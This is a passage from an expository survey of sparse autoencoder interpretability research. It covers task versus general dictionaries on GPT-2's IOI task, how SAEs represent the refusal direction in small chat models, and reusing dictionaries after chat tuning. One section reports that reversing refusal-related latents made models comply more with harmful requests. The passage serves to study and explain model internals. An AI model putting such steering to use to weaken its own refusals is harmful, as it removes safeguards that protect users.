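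They tried many properties for each latent and kept the one with the highest score. The properties included single names, positions, names in a particular position, the gender usually associated with a name, and groups of names. Many latents in both kinds of dictionary had a clear interpretation, and these latents were qualitatively similar across the two kinds. The interpretations also fitted the known roles of the heads. For instance, the outputs of name movers had latents for the indirect object, and heads that detect repetition had latents for the subject.

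This similarity counts in favour of general dictionaries, though the two kinds were not held to quite the same standard. A description could combine up to 10 names for a latent from a task dictionary and up to 30 for one from a general dictionary, and the higher limit makes it easier to find a group that fits.

Readable latents were also more useful for control in the task dictionaries, where choosing latents by their F1 score for an attribute worked almost as well as the unrestricted search. The general dictionaries again needed many changes. One reason may be that latents in both kinds of SAE seemed to respond to small, overlapping groups of names, so changing Mary to Mike would mean changing several latents that also respond to other names. It isn't clear why this caused more trouble in the general dictionaries.

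The researchers also tested whether the model's performance depended on the interpretable latents in task dictionaries. Keeping only latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. This is encouraging, but 0.6 is low enough that a latent that is always active could count as representing the order of the names.

### A stronger attribute hides a weaker one

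The task dictionaries also had faults, including occlusion, in which an SAE learns latents for a stronger attribute and largely misses a weaker one in the same activations. Occlusion appeared in the layer 10 query that represents all three attributes. Removing either name from this query changed the logit difference by about 0.5. However, the SAEs found latents for most indirect objects but very few subjects.

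More training did not solve the problem. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents on 100,000 prompts, for up to 6,000 passes through the data, and varied the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100. At the best settings, 85% of names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for their role as indirect object. The figure for their role as subject never exceeded about 10%.

Neither rarity nor width explains this. Each name is the subject about as often as it is the indirect object, and even 1,024 latents are more than enough for every name in both roles. The supervised directions for indirect objects were slightly longer on average, however, so the researchers tested whether this was the cause. They subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the indirect object's direction from each activation and trained new SAEs on the result:

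$$x_\alpha = x - \alpha\, u_{IO}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer latents for indirect objects and more for subjects. The prompts and the subjects' directions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that relative strength affects which latents the SAEs find.

A toy model gave a similar result. The researchers created artificial activations by adding one random vector from a stronger set to one from a weaker set, with the same average lengths as in GPT-2 Small. The SAEs easily found a latent for each strong vector but had more difficulty with the weak ones. This difference appeared when a match required an F1 score of 0.9, but shrank and then disappeared at lower thresholds. In GPT-2 Small, the difference was large even at 0.5, so something besides vector length probably contributes to occlusion there.

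This limits how much task data can help, because narrow prompts make every relevant concept frequent without making weak ones stronger. Someone reading the latents for this query would see the indirect object clearly and might conclude that the subject's name played no part.

### One distinction becomes many latents

The other fault is over-splitting, a form of feature splitting that affects even an attribute with only two values. In the same layer 10 query, the SAEs divided the order of the names among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same name order, and these sets mostly did not overlap. The researchers found no clear meaning in how the latents divided the prompts.

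SAEs trained with different random seeds or on different prompts produced latents for the order that were more alike than chance would predict, so the fragments are at least partly a consistent response to the activations rather than a result of overfitting to a particular set of prompts.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with two clouds of random points in 100 dimensions. The clouds were centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2, and a point's cloud could be identified more than 95% of the time. An SAE with only two latents learned one for each cloud at suitable penalties. But an SAE with 1,000 latents in suitably scaled random directions had a lower total loss than the best version of this two-latent solution at every penalty they tried. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

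This is probably because most of each activation in the toy model is noise. The centre contributes 4 to the average squared length of a point and the random variation contributes 100, so two latents that represent the clouds perfectly still leave nearly all of the error. Extra latents can reduce the error by fitting some of the variation. How much this explains in GPT-2 Small depends on how much the activations within each order vary for reasons unrelated to the order. The toy model shows that an SAE can learn many latents instead of two meaningful ones even with unlimited data.

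### Earlier and later experiments

General-purpose SAEs had looked better on this task in an earlier experiment. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on a residual stream layer of Pythia-410M, another small model, using about 7 million activations from the Pile, a broad text collection. They made a copy of each of 50 prompts with a different indirect object, ran the model on the original prompt with some latents set to their values from the copy, and measured how close its predictions came to those it made for the copy. The SAEs needed fewer and smaller changes than principal component analysis, which uses the directions of greatest variance. However, the sparser SAEs never came as close to the target predictions, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

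This is consistent with the results for GPT-2 Small. A general dictionary can be better than principal components and still be worse than a task dictionary or a supervised one, neither of which Cunningham and colleagues tested.

The first results for GPT-2 Small also understated what SAEs could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called their original choice of SAEs unfair in a June 2024 follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, and retrained the task dictionaries with better methods. A workshop paper on the same work, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, describes the original tests as mostly exploratory.

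The follow-up included gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another how strongly. Exchanging just two of their latents was nearly as accurate as supervised edits, although it removed more of the reconstruction. TopK SAEs, with only three active latents to match the three attributes, did better still in most cases. The conference version confirms that both types were competitive with supervised dictionaries, while task dictionaries with ReLU encoders remained much worse.

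Some of this success depended on knowing the task. For the ReLU and gated SAEs, the researchers selected the penalty and training checkpoint whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. This comparison requires pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one known attribute. The researchers skipped this search for the TopK SAEs, but they also relied on knowing the attributes when they chose three latents.

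Sparsity was a better predictor of edit quality than the share of the logit difference that the reconstruction recovered. The gated SAEs gave better edits than the ReLU SAEs, but their directions were somewhat less similar to the supervised directions. A dictionary can therefore be good for control without reproducing the directions that people would have chosen.

The conference version adds two small tests on other tasks. In one, GPT-2 Small must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping two latents of a task dictionary gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit.

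The other test used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In each prompt, a child loves an animal and a sport, and the model must continue the text after "both". Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the model's pretraining text, which makes them general dictionaries. Changing up to eight latents did not achieve the full effect of a supervised edit. These SAEs had 32 or 64 active latents, so eight were a small part of the activation, whereas in the IOI test two of three active latents were a large part. The test had no task dictionary for comparison, so it does not show how much the training text mattered.

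### Limits of the comparison

No test on this task has compared task and general dictionaries using the newer encoders for both. The follow-up retrained only the task dictionaries, so the claim that general ones need far more changes still depends on results from lightly tuned ReLU SAEs. Changing the encoder and training method made a large difference for task dictionaries and might do the same for general ones.

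The task and general dictionaries also differed in L0, and the published ranges are hard to compare because one was measured on task prompts and the other on web text. Among the general dictionaries, those with fewer active latents usually did better on the IOI tests, even when they were worse at reconstructing web text. The researchers also trained fewer general dictionaries, because each one took more compute. The evidence favours task dictionaries for control, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

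The supervised benchmark also requires someone to already understand the algorithm. IOI is therefore useful for testing SAEs but isn't typical of the cases where people need them, since a researcher with reliable labels for every attribute could use the supervised directions instead. If IOI were unfamiliar, nobody would know that the subject's name was missing from the dictionary or that ten unexplained latents all represented the order of the names.

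When the training data are narrow, the decoder's bias can also absorb anything that is the same in all the prompts, so the SAE may have no latent for it even if the model depends on it. A sufficiently wide SAE could also learn combinations of attributes instead of the attributes themselves. The SAEs here had far too few latents to learn all of the task's combinations of names and order, of which there are about 93,000, but this limit would not apply to a task with only a few hundred.

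Narrow prompts can also make a latent look more specialised than it is. On the IOI prompts, one latent seemed to detect indirect objects whose names begin with E. Makelov and colleagues found that on web text it was also active before other words beginning with E, apparently when such a word had occurred earlier in the text. It seems to belong to a general mechanism for repeating earlier words.

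## Refusal in a small chat model

The comparison on GPT-2 Small left the effect of the training text uncertain, because the dictionaries also differed in width, L0 and amount of training. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) removed most of those differences by training two SAEs in the same way on the same layer of a chat model, one on web text and the other on conversations. They then compared how well each SAE represented the model's refusal of harmful requests.

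The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has about half a billion parameters. Refusal matters more in practice than completing a sentence with the right name, and researchers had already proposed how models represent it, so the dictionaries could be checked against that proposal.

### The refusal direction

Earlier research, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, had found that a single direction in the residual stream consistently mediates refusal. To find this direction in Qwen, Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions, each with one harmful and one harmless instruction. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model's reply, and took the difference between the two averages:

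$$r = \mathbb{E}[x \mid harmful] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid harmless]$$

The activations came from the residual stream at layer 13 of 24. Like the supervised directions in the IOI experiments, $r$ comes from averages over labelled prompts. What the two groups have in common cancels out, leaving everything that differs between them on average.

To get an SAE's version of the direction, one replaces every activation with its reconstruction. The decoder's bias is the same for all prompts, so it cancels too, and only the latents are left:

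$$\hat{r} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \mid harmful] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \mid harmless] = \sum_i \mu_i\, d_i$$

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid harmful] - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid harmless]$$

If a latent's activation averages 2 on the harmful prompts and 0.5 on the harmless ones, its coefficient $\mu_i$ is 1.5, and the latent contributes 1.5 times its direction $d_i$. A latent that is more active on harmless prompts gets a negative coefficient. The researchers scaled every $d_i$ to length one so that the coefficients are comparable.

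This turns the refusal direction into a weighted sum of latents, which a person can try to interpret. The result is a good explanation only if $\hat{r}$ is close to $r$, a few latents account for most of $\hat{r}$, and those latents have a clear meaning.

### Two SAEs with different training text

Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, ReLU encoders and identical settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. The general SAE was trained on the Pile, and the domain-specific SAE was trained on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of instructions and replies from various chat models.

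Chat models expect special markers at the start and end of each turn, and the researchers added Qwen's markers to both kinds of text. They put each Pile passage where the user's message would go and followed it with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The Pile SAE therefore trained on the position where the researchers measured the refusal direction, although in its training data that position followed web text instead of a request.

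| SAE | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Pile | LmSys | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| LmSys | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

Each SAE was more accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, even though it used fewer active latents there than the other SAE. The LmSys SAE was about as far behind on web text as it was ahead on chat. Even on chat, using its reconstructions raised Qwen's loss by 0.39, so it leaves out a good deal of what the model uses to predict the next token.

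The Pile SAE gave a much worse account of refusal, although its scores were only slightly worse. These scores are averages, so a rare concept barely affects them.

### Fidelity

Kissane and colleagues compared $\hat{r}$ with $r$ by cosine similarity and by relative squared error:

$$RE = \frac{\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert r \rVert_2^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores length. If $\hat{r}$ pointed the same way as $r$ but were half as long, the cosine similarity would be 1 and the relative error would be 0.25. Relative error is useful here because ReLU SAEs tend to shrink activations.

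The LmSys SAE was clearly better on both measures. In this test, errors that affect harmful and harmless prompts equally cancel out, and errors that vary randomly between prompts shrink when averaged over 64 prompts. The Pile SAE's worse scores therefore probably come from systematic errors, and its reconstructions seem to lose part of what distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one.

The researchers also trained an SAE on only the instructions from LmSys, without the replies. This SAE saw 100 million tokens, a quarter as much text, but it still beat the Pile SAE on cosine similarity and many of the other tests. The advantage of chat data therefore doesn't require more text or examples of models refusing. It makes sense that examples of refusals weren't needed, because the researchers measured the direction at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the request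 but not yet written a reply. Kissane and colleagues think replies may matter for other concepts, and that replies written by Qwen might work better than those in LmSys.

### One latent against more than 32

An accurate reconstruction could still be spread over hundreds of latents. To measure sparsity, the researchers ranked each SAE's latents by the size of $\mu_i$, took the top $k$, and fitted new coefficients to bring their sum as close as possible to the true direction:

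$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \Big\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

With a single latent, the remaining relative error is $1 - \cos^2(d_1, r)$, so it depends only on how closely the latent's direction $d_1$ matches $r$.

Suppose the refusal direction were the two-dimensional vector (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary with a latent for that direction, (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the vector exactly using that latent alone, with a coefficient of 2. A dictionary that contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no latent for the refusal direction, but it can still rebuild the vector exactly by using both latents. Using only (0, 1) would leave a relative squared error of 1.44/4 = 0.36.

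In Qwen, it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the LmSys SAE. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the Pile SAE either lacks the relevant concepts or splits them across many latents.

The exact number depends on the order in which latents are added. A latent can have a large coefficient without pointing in nearly the same direction as $r$. In the LmSys SAE, the latent with the largest coefficient was also closest to the refusal direction, but in the Pile SAE, the closest latent wasn't among the top three by coefficient. A search for the best combination, like the one Makelov and colleagues used for IOI, might therefore need fewer Pile latents.

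A single latent was not enough, however. The researchers also compared every latent's direction with $r$, a comparison that doesn't depend on ranking latents by coefficient. The best LmSys latent had a much higher cosine similarity with $r$ than any Pile latent, and it had a stronger causal effect on refusal than the best Pile latent.

### What the leading latents respond to

The researchers then examined the three latents with the largest coefficients in each SAE by reading the passages that activated each latent most strongly, out of about 4 million tokens of LmSys text.

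| SAE | Coefficient | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys | 1.55 | chat markers at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| LmSys | 0.92 | the same, often when the request involves sexual content |
| LmSys | −0.79 | chat markers at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | chat markers, but often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | line breaks and sometimes chat markers, often in text about chemistry |
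| Pile | −0.84 | chat markers at the end of a harmless instruction |

The LmSys latents give a fairly clear explanation of refusal, since two are active after harmful requests and one after harmless requests. The first two overlap, which looks like mild feature splitting. The Pile SAE has a close counterpart to the latent for harmless requests, but its other two latents have no obvious connection to refusal. The latent often active in text about chemistry may have a large coefficient simply because some harmful requests involve chemicals.

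The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction was easier to interpret. It is often active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and Kissane and colleagues think it represents references to harm in general. They guess that web text contains plenty of harmful material but few harmful instructions. If this latent is mostly active on the harmful words themselves, it would be less active at the end of the prompt, which may be why its coefficient was not among the largest.

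Kissane and colleagues call their interpretations shallow and possibly flawed. They relied on the strongest activations, which can make a latent look more specific than it is. They also used chat passages for both SAEs, so a Pile latent that seems obscure in those passages may have a clear meaning on web text. Knowing that meaning wouldn't help much in explaining why a chat model refuses a request, though.

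### Base or chat model, web or chat text

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Anyone training an SAE for a chat model therefore has to choose which model's activations to use, as well as which text. To separate the effects of these choices, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, again one on the Pile and one on LmSys, with the same tokens, settings and chat markers as before. They then tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

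The SAE trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt this direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. Write $S$ for the cosine similarity that an SAE reaches, with its model and text in brackets:

$$S(base,\ LmSys) > S(chat,\ Pile)$$

Subtracting both sides from $S(chat, LmSys)$ reverses the inequality:

$$S(chat,\ LmSys) - S(base,\ LmSys) < S(chat,\ LmSys) - S(chat,\ Pile)$$

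For the refusal direction, training the SAE on the wrong text did more harm than training it on the wrong model. The best single latent was also closer to the refusal direction in the base-model SAE trained on LmSys than in the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile.

How far this result generalises depends on how much the two models differ and how much the two datasets differ. Dictionaries trained on a base model often still work after the model has been tuned, which suggests that tuning changes the activations fairly little. If it had changed Qwen more, training on the wrong model would have mattered more. The Pile and LmSys, by contrast, are very different kinds of text, and a smaller change of text might have mattered less than the choice of model.

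### One direction as the standard

The post is an interim report on one very small model. Kissane and colleagues trained one standard ReLU SAE for each combination of model and text, without varying the random seed or the sparsity penalty. Newer encoders greatly improved the task dictionaries on the IOI task, and they might also help a Pile SAE represent refusal. Random variation between training runs is a less convincing explanation for such a large gap in sparsity, though more runs would settle the question.

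A deeper problem is that these tests take the refusal direction as ground truth. By definition, $r$ only separates the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one. If Qwen refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, the two averages differ both in what the user asked for and in what the model is about to do. The description of the main LmSys latent is ambiguous in the same way, because the latent could represent that a request is harmful or that a refusal is coming. Telling these apart would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

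There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes four, each of which leads to a different style of refusal, and finds that some SAE latents are shared between kinds of refusal while others are specific to one. An individual researcher's forum post, *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, reports that a single direction approximated refusal well in a small Qwen chat model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the direction changed from layer to layer, and refusal looked more like a combination of several directions. The Qwen family may therefore be unusually well suited to a test that assumes a single direction.

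If refusal has several components, a dictionary with one latent for each would be more informative than a dictionary with a single latent for their average. The sparsity test would still favour the single latent.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a general-purpose SAE, trained on the base version of a small model and applied to the instruction-tuned version. The SAE divided the refusal direction into seven latents, which mostly concern the tone and wording of a refusal, such as hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one of the seven produces the token that opens a refusal, and this token carries the causal effect. Seven latents are worse than one by the sparsity test, but they could be a better explanation because they separate the part that starts the refusal from the parts that set its tone.

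It is also a case where a general dictionary gave a readable account of refusal, which the Pile SAE did not. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the seven latents were ranked by how much more active each was on refusals than on wrong answers, whereas Kissane and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

### Larger models

The problem with general dictionaries also occurs outside Qwen. Krzyzanowski first noticed it in Gemma 2 2B, where a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on pretraining text needed many latents to represent the refusal direction.

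Dictionaries trained on base models can still help to explain refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied such dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10 latents closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then kept the 20 across all layers with the largest estimated effect on how the model begins its reply. Reversing their activations made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

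So even where the refusal direction is spread over many latents, a small group of them may be enough to influence the behaviour. The 20 latents here could come from any layer, so their number isn't comparable with the 32 in Qwen. This test also used only base-model dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether chat data would have helped.

Even training an SAE on the right kind of text doesn't guarantee that a single latent will capture refusal. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes SAEs for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, though several times larger than this Qwen. The SAEs were trained on instruction datasets and on text that Phi-3 Mini had generated. According to Kissane and colleagues, matching the effect of the refusal direction took combinations of latents in Phi-3 Mini, while one latent was enough in Qwen.

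Most tests of chat data on larger models have measured something other than the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues mention McGrath's claim that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct, SAEs trained on LmSys found the most effective latents for chat applications. Using other text or a base model worked less well, so the text and the model both seem to have mattered there.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a March 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Like the Pile SAE, the Gemma Scope dictionaries for that model were trained on a chat model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user messages. Training new dictionaries on chat data or fine-tuning the existing ones improved the detection of harmful requests, but both still did worse than linear probes. The researchers found no systematic difference in detection between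 starting from the base model's dictionaries and starting from the chat model's. This agrees with the Qwen result that the text used to train a dictionary matters more than the model.

Chat data therefore also helps in a model almost 20 times as large as Qwen 1.5 0.5B. But the most striking result, one latent compared with more than 32, has much less support outside that small model.

### One SAE for every task

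Kissane and colleagues were pleased that better data worked, and expected it to be a reliable way for others to improve SAEs that fall short. But they had hoped to train an SAE once and use it for any question about a model, and now thought this much less likely. They recommend considering a domain dictionary when an existing SAE fails on another task that matters for safety.

They suggest two ways to get an SAE that works on many kinds of text. One is to train an extremely wide SAE on diverse data. As a first test, they propose repeating their experiments with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents.

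OpenAI has used an even wider general dictionary to study chat models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen SAEs, trained on the pretraining text of GPT-4o's base model. The researchers applied it to conversations with tuned versions of the model to study how narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave more broadly. So a wide general dictionary can be useful for explaining chat behaviour. It is less clear that width would solve the problem in Qwen, because GPT-4o is much larger, the behaviour is different, and this SAE used a TopK encoder.

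The other suggestion is to tune an existing general dictionary on a small amount of chat data. Smith and colleagues recommend this as the default for chat models because it worked about as well in their tests as training a new dictionary from scratch.

In the discussion under the Qwen post, one participant guessed that training only on harmful requests and refusals would cause more feature splitting, because a wide SAE would have latents to spare for unusual combinations of a few concepts. Another suggested reducing the width to compensate. When Smith and colleagues added the harmful and harmless prompts from their detection task to the chat data, they found no significant difference in performance, so ordinary conversations seem to have provided most of the benefit for Gemma 2 9B.

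## Reusing a dictionary after the model has been tuned

Developers tune models often, and training new SAEs after each change takes a lot of compute. An old dictionary may not match a chat model in three ways: tuning has changed the weights, the text consists of user requests rather than web pages, and the chat format uses special markers to separate the turns of a conversation. For the refusal direction in Qwen, the mismatch in text did more harm than the mismatch in weights, but that result covers one direction in one small model.

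### From base models to chat models

In a July 2024 report, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. They tested the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each model, they trained an SAE on the middle layer's residual stream, using text from the Pile. They then applied each SAE to the other version's activations on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, so only the model's weights changed.

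For Mistral and Qwen, the base model's SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own SAE did. In Mistral it used more active latents, so the fit was slightly worse. Loss recovered is a lenient measure here too, because replacing the chat model's activations with zeros raises its loss from 1.70 to 10.37.

The SAEs for Gemma v1 2B did not transfer. Tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount, which Kissane and colleagues think explains the failure. Comparing the model's weights before and after tuning is therefore a quick check before reusing a dictionary.

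Even in Mistral and Qwen, the SAEs failed on a few activation vectors with unusually large norms (lengths). These made up about 0.2% of tokens in the chat version of Mistral, and nearly all were line breaks or the marker that opens a text. The researchers left them out of the main tests because squared error weights them heavily. If the activations on 0.2% of tokens were 30 times as long as usual, their squared lengths would be 900 times as large. Failing to reconstruct them at all would then add 1.8 times as much error as failing to reconstruct all the others. The errors also spread, because later tokens take in information from these positions.

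Kissane and colleagues solved this problem by training the base Mistral SAE further on the chat model's activations from 5 million tokens. The SAE then reconstructed those activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with a lower L0 and with no outliers excluded. They did not check whether its latents were as readable.

This extra training still used the Pile. In a small test on about 50 instructions and Mistral's replies, both SAEs were less accurate than on the Pile, so training one on the chat model had not solved the problem of unfamiliar text.

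### Separating the text from the weights

A larger study allows a comparison of the two drawbacks. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. They trained SAEs on the base models with 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and a TopK encoder that kept 100 of them, so differences in L0 could not distort the comparison. They left out the tokens that open and close a text, where many of the outliers in the earlier experiment occurred.

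Write $U$ for the unexplained variance, which is one minus the explained variance, with the model and the text in brackets. The total cost of moving a base SAE to a chat model and its conversations is then the sum of two steps:

$$U(chat, conv) - U(base, web) = [U(base, conv) - U(base, web)] + [U(chat, conv) - U(base, conv)]$$

The new text degraded performance by about 5% (the first bracket), and the new weights degraded it by another 2–3% (the second). These figures are apparently percentage points.

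The split is only approximate, because the first step compares unexplained variance across two datasets. It might also have been different if the model had been changed before the text. The comparison with new SAEs trained on the chat models' own conversations is more reliable, because both kinds of SAE were tested on the same activations. In that comparison, the base SAEs were about 9% worse, although the new SAEs had trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs.

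The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. That data could well explain why tuning changed the activations so little, but it is less clear why it would help an SAE trained only on web text.

Galichin and colleagues propose that tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active, rather than creating new ones, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the base SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE had captured some of what tuning changed.

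The active latents also differed. The number of latents active for both activations, divided by the number active for either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents for each activation, the two shared between 18 and 67.

Both results are consistent with feature drift, but neither test is demanding. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length. Any SAE with an error below 20% would pass the first test. The overlap result also needs a control, because two equally different activations from the same model might share just as few latents. New concepts could also lie in the part of the chat activations that the base SAE fails to reconstruct.

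### How a good average can hide a missing concept

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They fitted a weighted sum of the base SAE's leading latents to it, much as Kissane and colleagues had done in Qwen. The sum's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.30 with eight latents and 0.51 with 64. Even the 64-latent sum left 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained, but intervening with the fitted direction still changed how often the model refused.

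The fit probably understates what the dictionary contains, because it allowed only positive weights and left out latents that are more active on harmless requests. One of those latents was among the three leading latents in Qwen. Galichin and colleagues report no such fit for the SAEs trained on conversations, so it's unclear how much better those would do. Still, an SAE that loses only a few points of explained variance can explain refusal poorly.

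The arithmetic shows why. Suppose an SAE rebuilds everything except one concept, which adds the vector $c$ to the activation on a fraction $p$ of tokens. If $V$ is the variance of the activations, the explained variance falls by about

$$\Delta EV = \frac{p\,\lVert c \rVert_2^2}{V}$$

If $c$ has length 2, $V$ is 100, and the concept occurs on one token in 1,000, the explained variance falls by 0.004 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

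Testing the SAE only on tokens where the concept is present helps little. The error there is 4 and the variance is 100, so the SAE still seems to explain about 96% of the variance. Testing it on a difference between averages, like the one that defines the refusal direction, is far more revealing, because the subtraction leaves only $c$, and this SAE captures none of it.

The reconstruction may also contain a concept that is split across many latents, so that no single latent reveals it to a reader. The fit in Gemma stopped at 64 latents, so it can't distinguish this from a real gap.

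Squared error gives heavy weight to rare activations that are very long, such as the outliers in Mistral, and almost none to rare concepts that add only a little to an activation, such as refusal. A low average error is therefore good evidence that the dictionary reconstructs the outliers well, but weak evidence about how well it captures refusal.

### Whole conversations instead of blocks

Researchers usually prepare SAE training data by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of equal length. A conversation may therefore follow an unrelated text in the same block. Because the model's attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, its activations on the conversation differ from what they would be without the earlier text. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, call this attention contamination. Their method, FAST, runs the model on one conversation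 at a time, with the chat markers in place.

They tested FAST on seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, they trained SAEs on blocks of 2,048 tokens from the Pile, on similar blocks made from conversations, and on whole conversations. The first two datasets differ in their text, and the last two differ in their format. Each SAE trained on about 41 million tokens, a tenth as many as the Qwen SAEs in the refusal experiment.

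GPT-4o rated the readability of latents from 1 to 5, using the five passages that activated each most strongly. Li and colleagues count 4 and 5 as high quality. The table's mean squared errors are for ReLU SAEs at layer 18, converted back from the logarithms that Li and colleagues report.

| Training text | High-quality latents, Llama 3.2 3B | Error on chat markers, Qwen2.5 7B | Error on all tokens, Qwen2.5 7B |
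|---|---|---|---|
| Pile in blocks | 7.0% | 36.7 | 4.0 |
| Conversations in blocks | 10.2% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Whole conversations | 21.1% | 1.6 | 2.6 |

In the conference summary, Li and colleagues claim up to three times as many high-quality latents as with the Pile, but that figure includes the benefit of using conversations at all. Keeping the conversations whole roughly doubled the share of high-quality latents. Nearly four in five latents still had a rating of 3 or lower.

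In Qwen2.5 7B, the choice of text affected reconstruction more than the format did. Switching from the Pile to conversations reduced the error on chat markers by a factor of 13, and keeping the conversations whole reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. Across all tokens, the format changed the error by only 6%.

In Qwen2.5 3B, the result was the other way round. Using the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 46–51% with the SAEs trained on the Pile and by 40–41% with those trained on conversations in blocks. With the SAEs trained on whole conversations, the loss changed by less than 0.2%.

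The outliers may be part of the reason. In the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Kissane and colleagues found them only on opening markers and within the first ten positions of a text. A 2,048-token block has only one beginning, which often falls in the middle of a conversation. FAST starts a new, properly formatted text with each conversation, so the SAE trains on many more of these outliers. If this is right, mixing in some correctly formatted openings might achieve much of the benefit.

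Li and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that unrelated text makes the training signal noisier. They measure this with the ratio

$$GSNR = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which a batch of activations pushes the SAE's weights. If unrelated text adds random variation to $g$ without changing its average, the denominator grows and the ratio falls. To test this, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio fell from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.24 over the first 100 training steps.

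This is decent evidence that unrelated text adds noise, though 100 steps are a tiny part of a 320,000-step run. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the extra text also moves the conversation away from the beginning. FAST's advantage does not come from longer context, since lowering its limit on conversation length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048 gave nearly the same results.

The reconstruction results need more caution than the readability scores. Li and colleagues don't compare L0, and the same sparsity penalty can give different L0 values on different text. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, their JumpReLU SAE's error was about 17,000 times smaller than their ReLU SAE's. A gap this large probably means that the JumpReLU SAE used far more latents, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about its dictionary. Li and colleagues describe adding chat markers as a step of FAST but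 don't mention it for the blocks. If the blocks lacked markers, some of the improvement on markers would come simply from including them.

FAST did not always do better, either. In an early layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST had 25 times the error of one trained on the Pile. The evidence for keeping conversations whole is good but not conclusive. Since FAST also shortened training by about 15–21% in the runs that Li and colleagues timed, there is little reason not to try it. It may matter most for behaviours such as refusal, which researchers often measure on the markers just before the reply.

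### An image model in a new domain

Reusing a dictionary can also fail outside language models. CLIP represents images and captions in a common space, and LoRA tunes a model with little compute by adding a small correction to its weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* compares the original CLIP with a generic SAE, a tuned CLIP with the same SAE, and a tuned CLIP with an SAE trained for the new domain.

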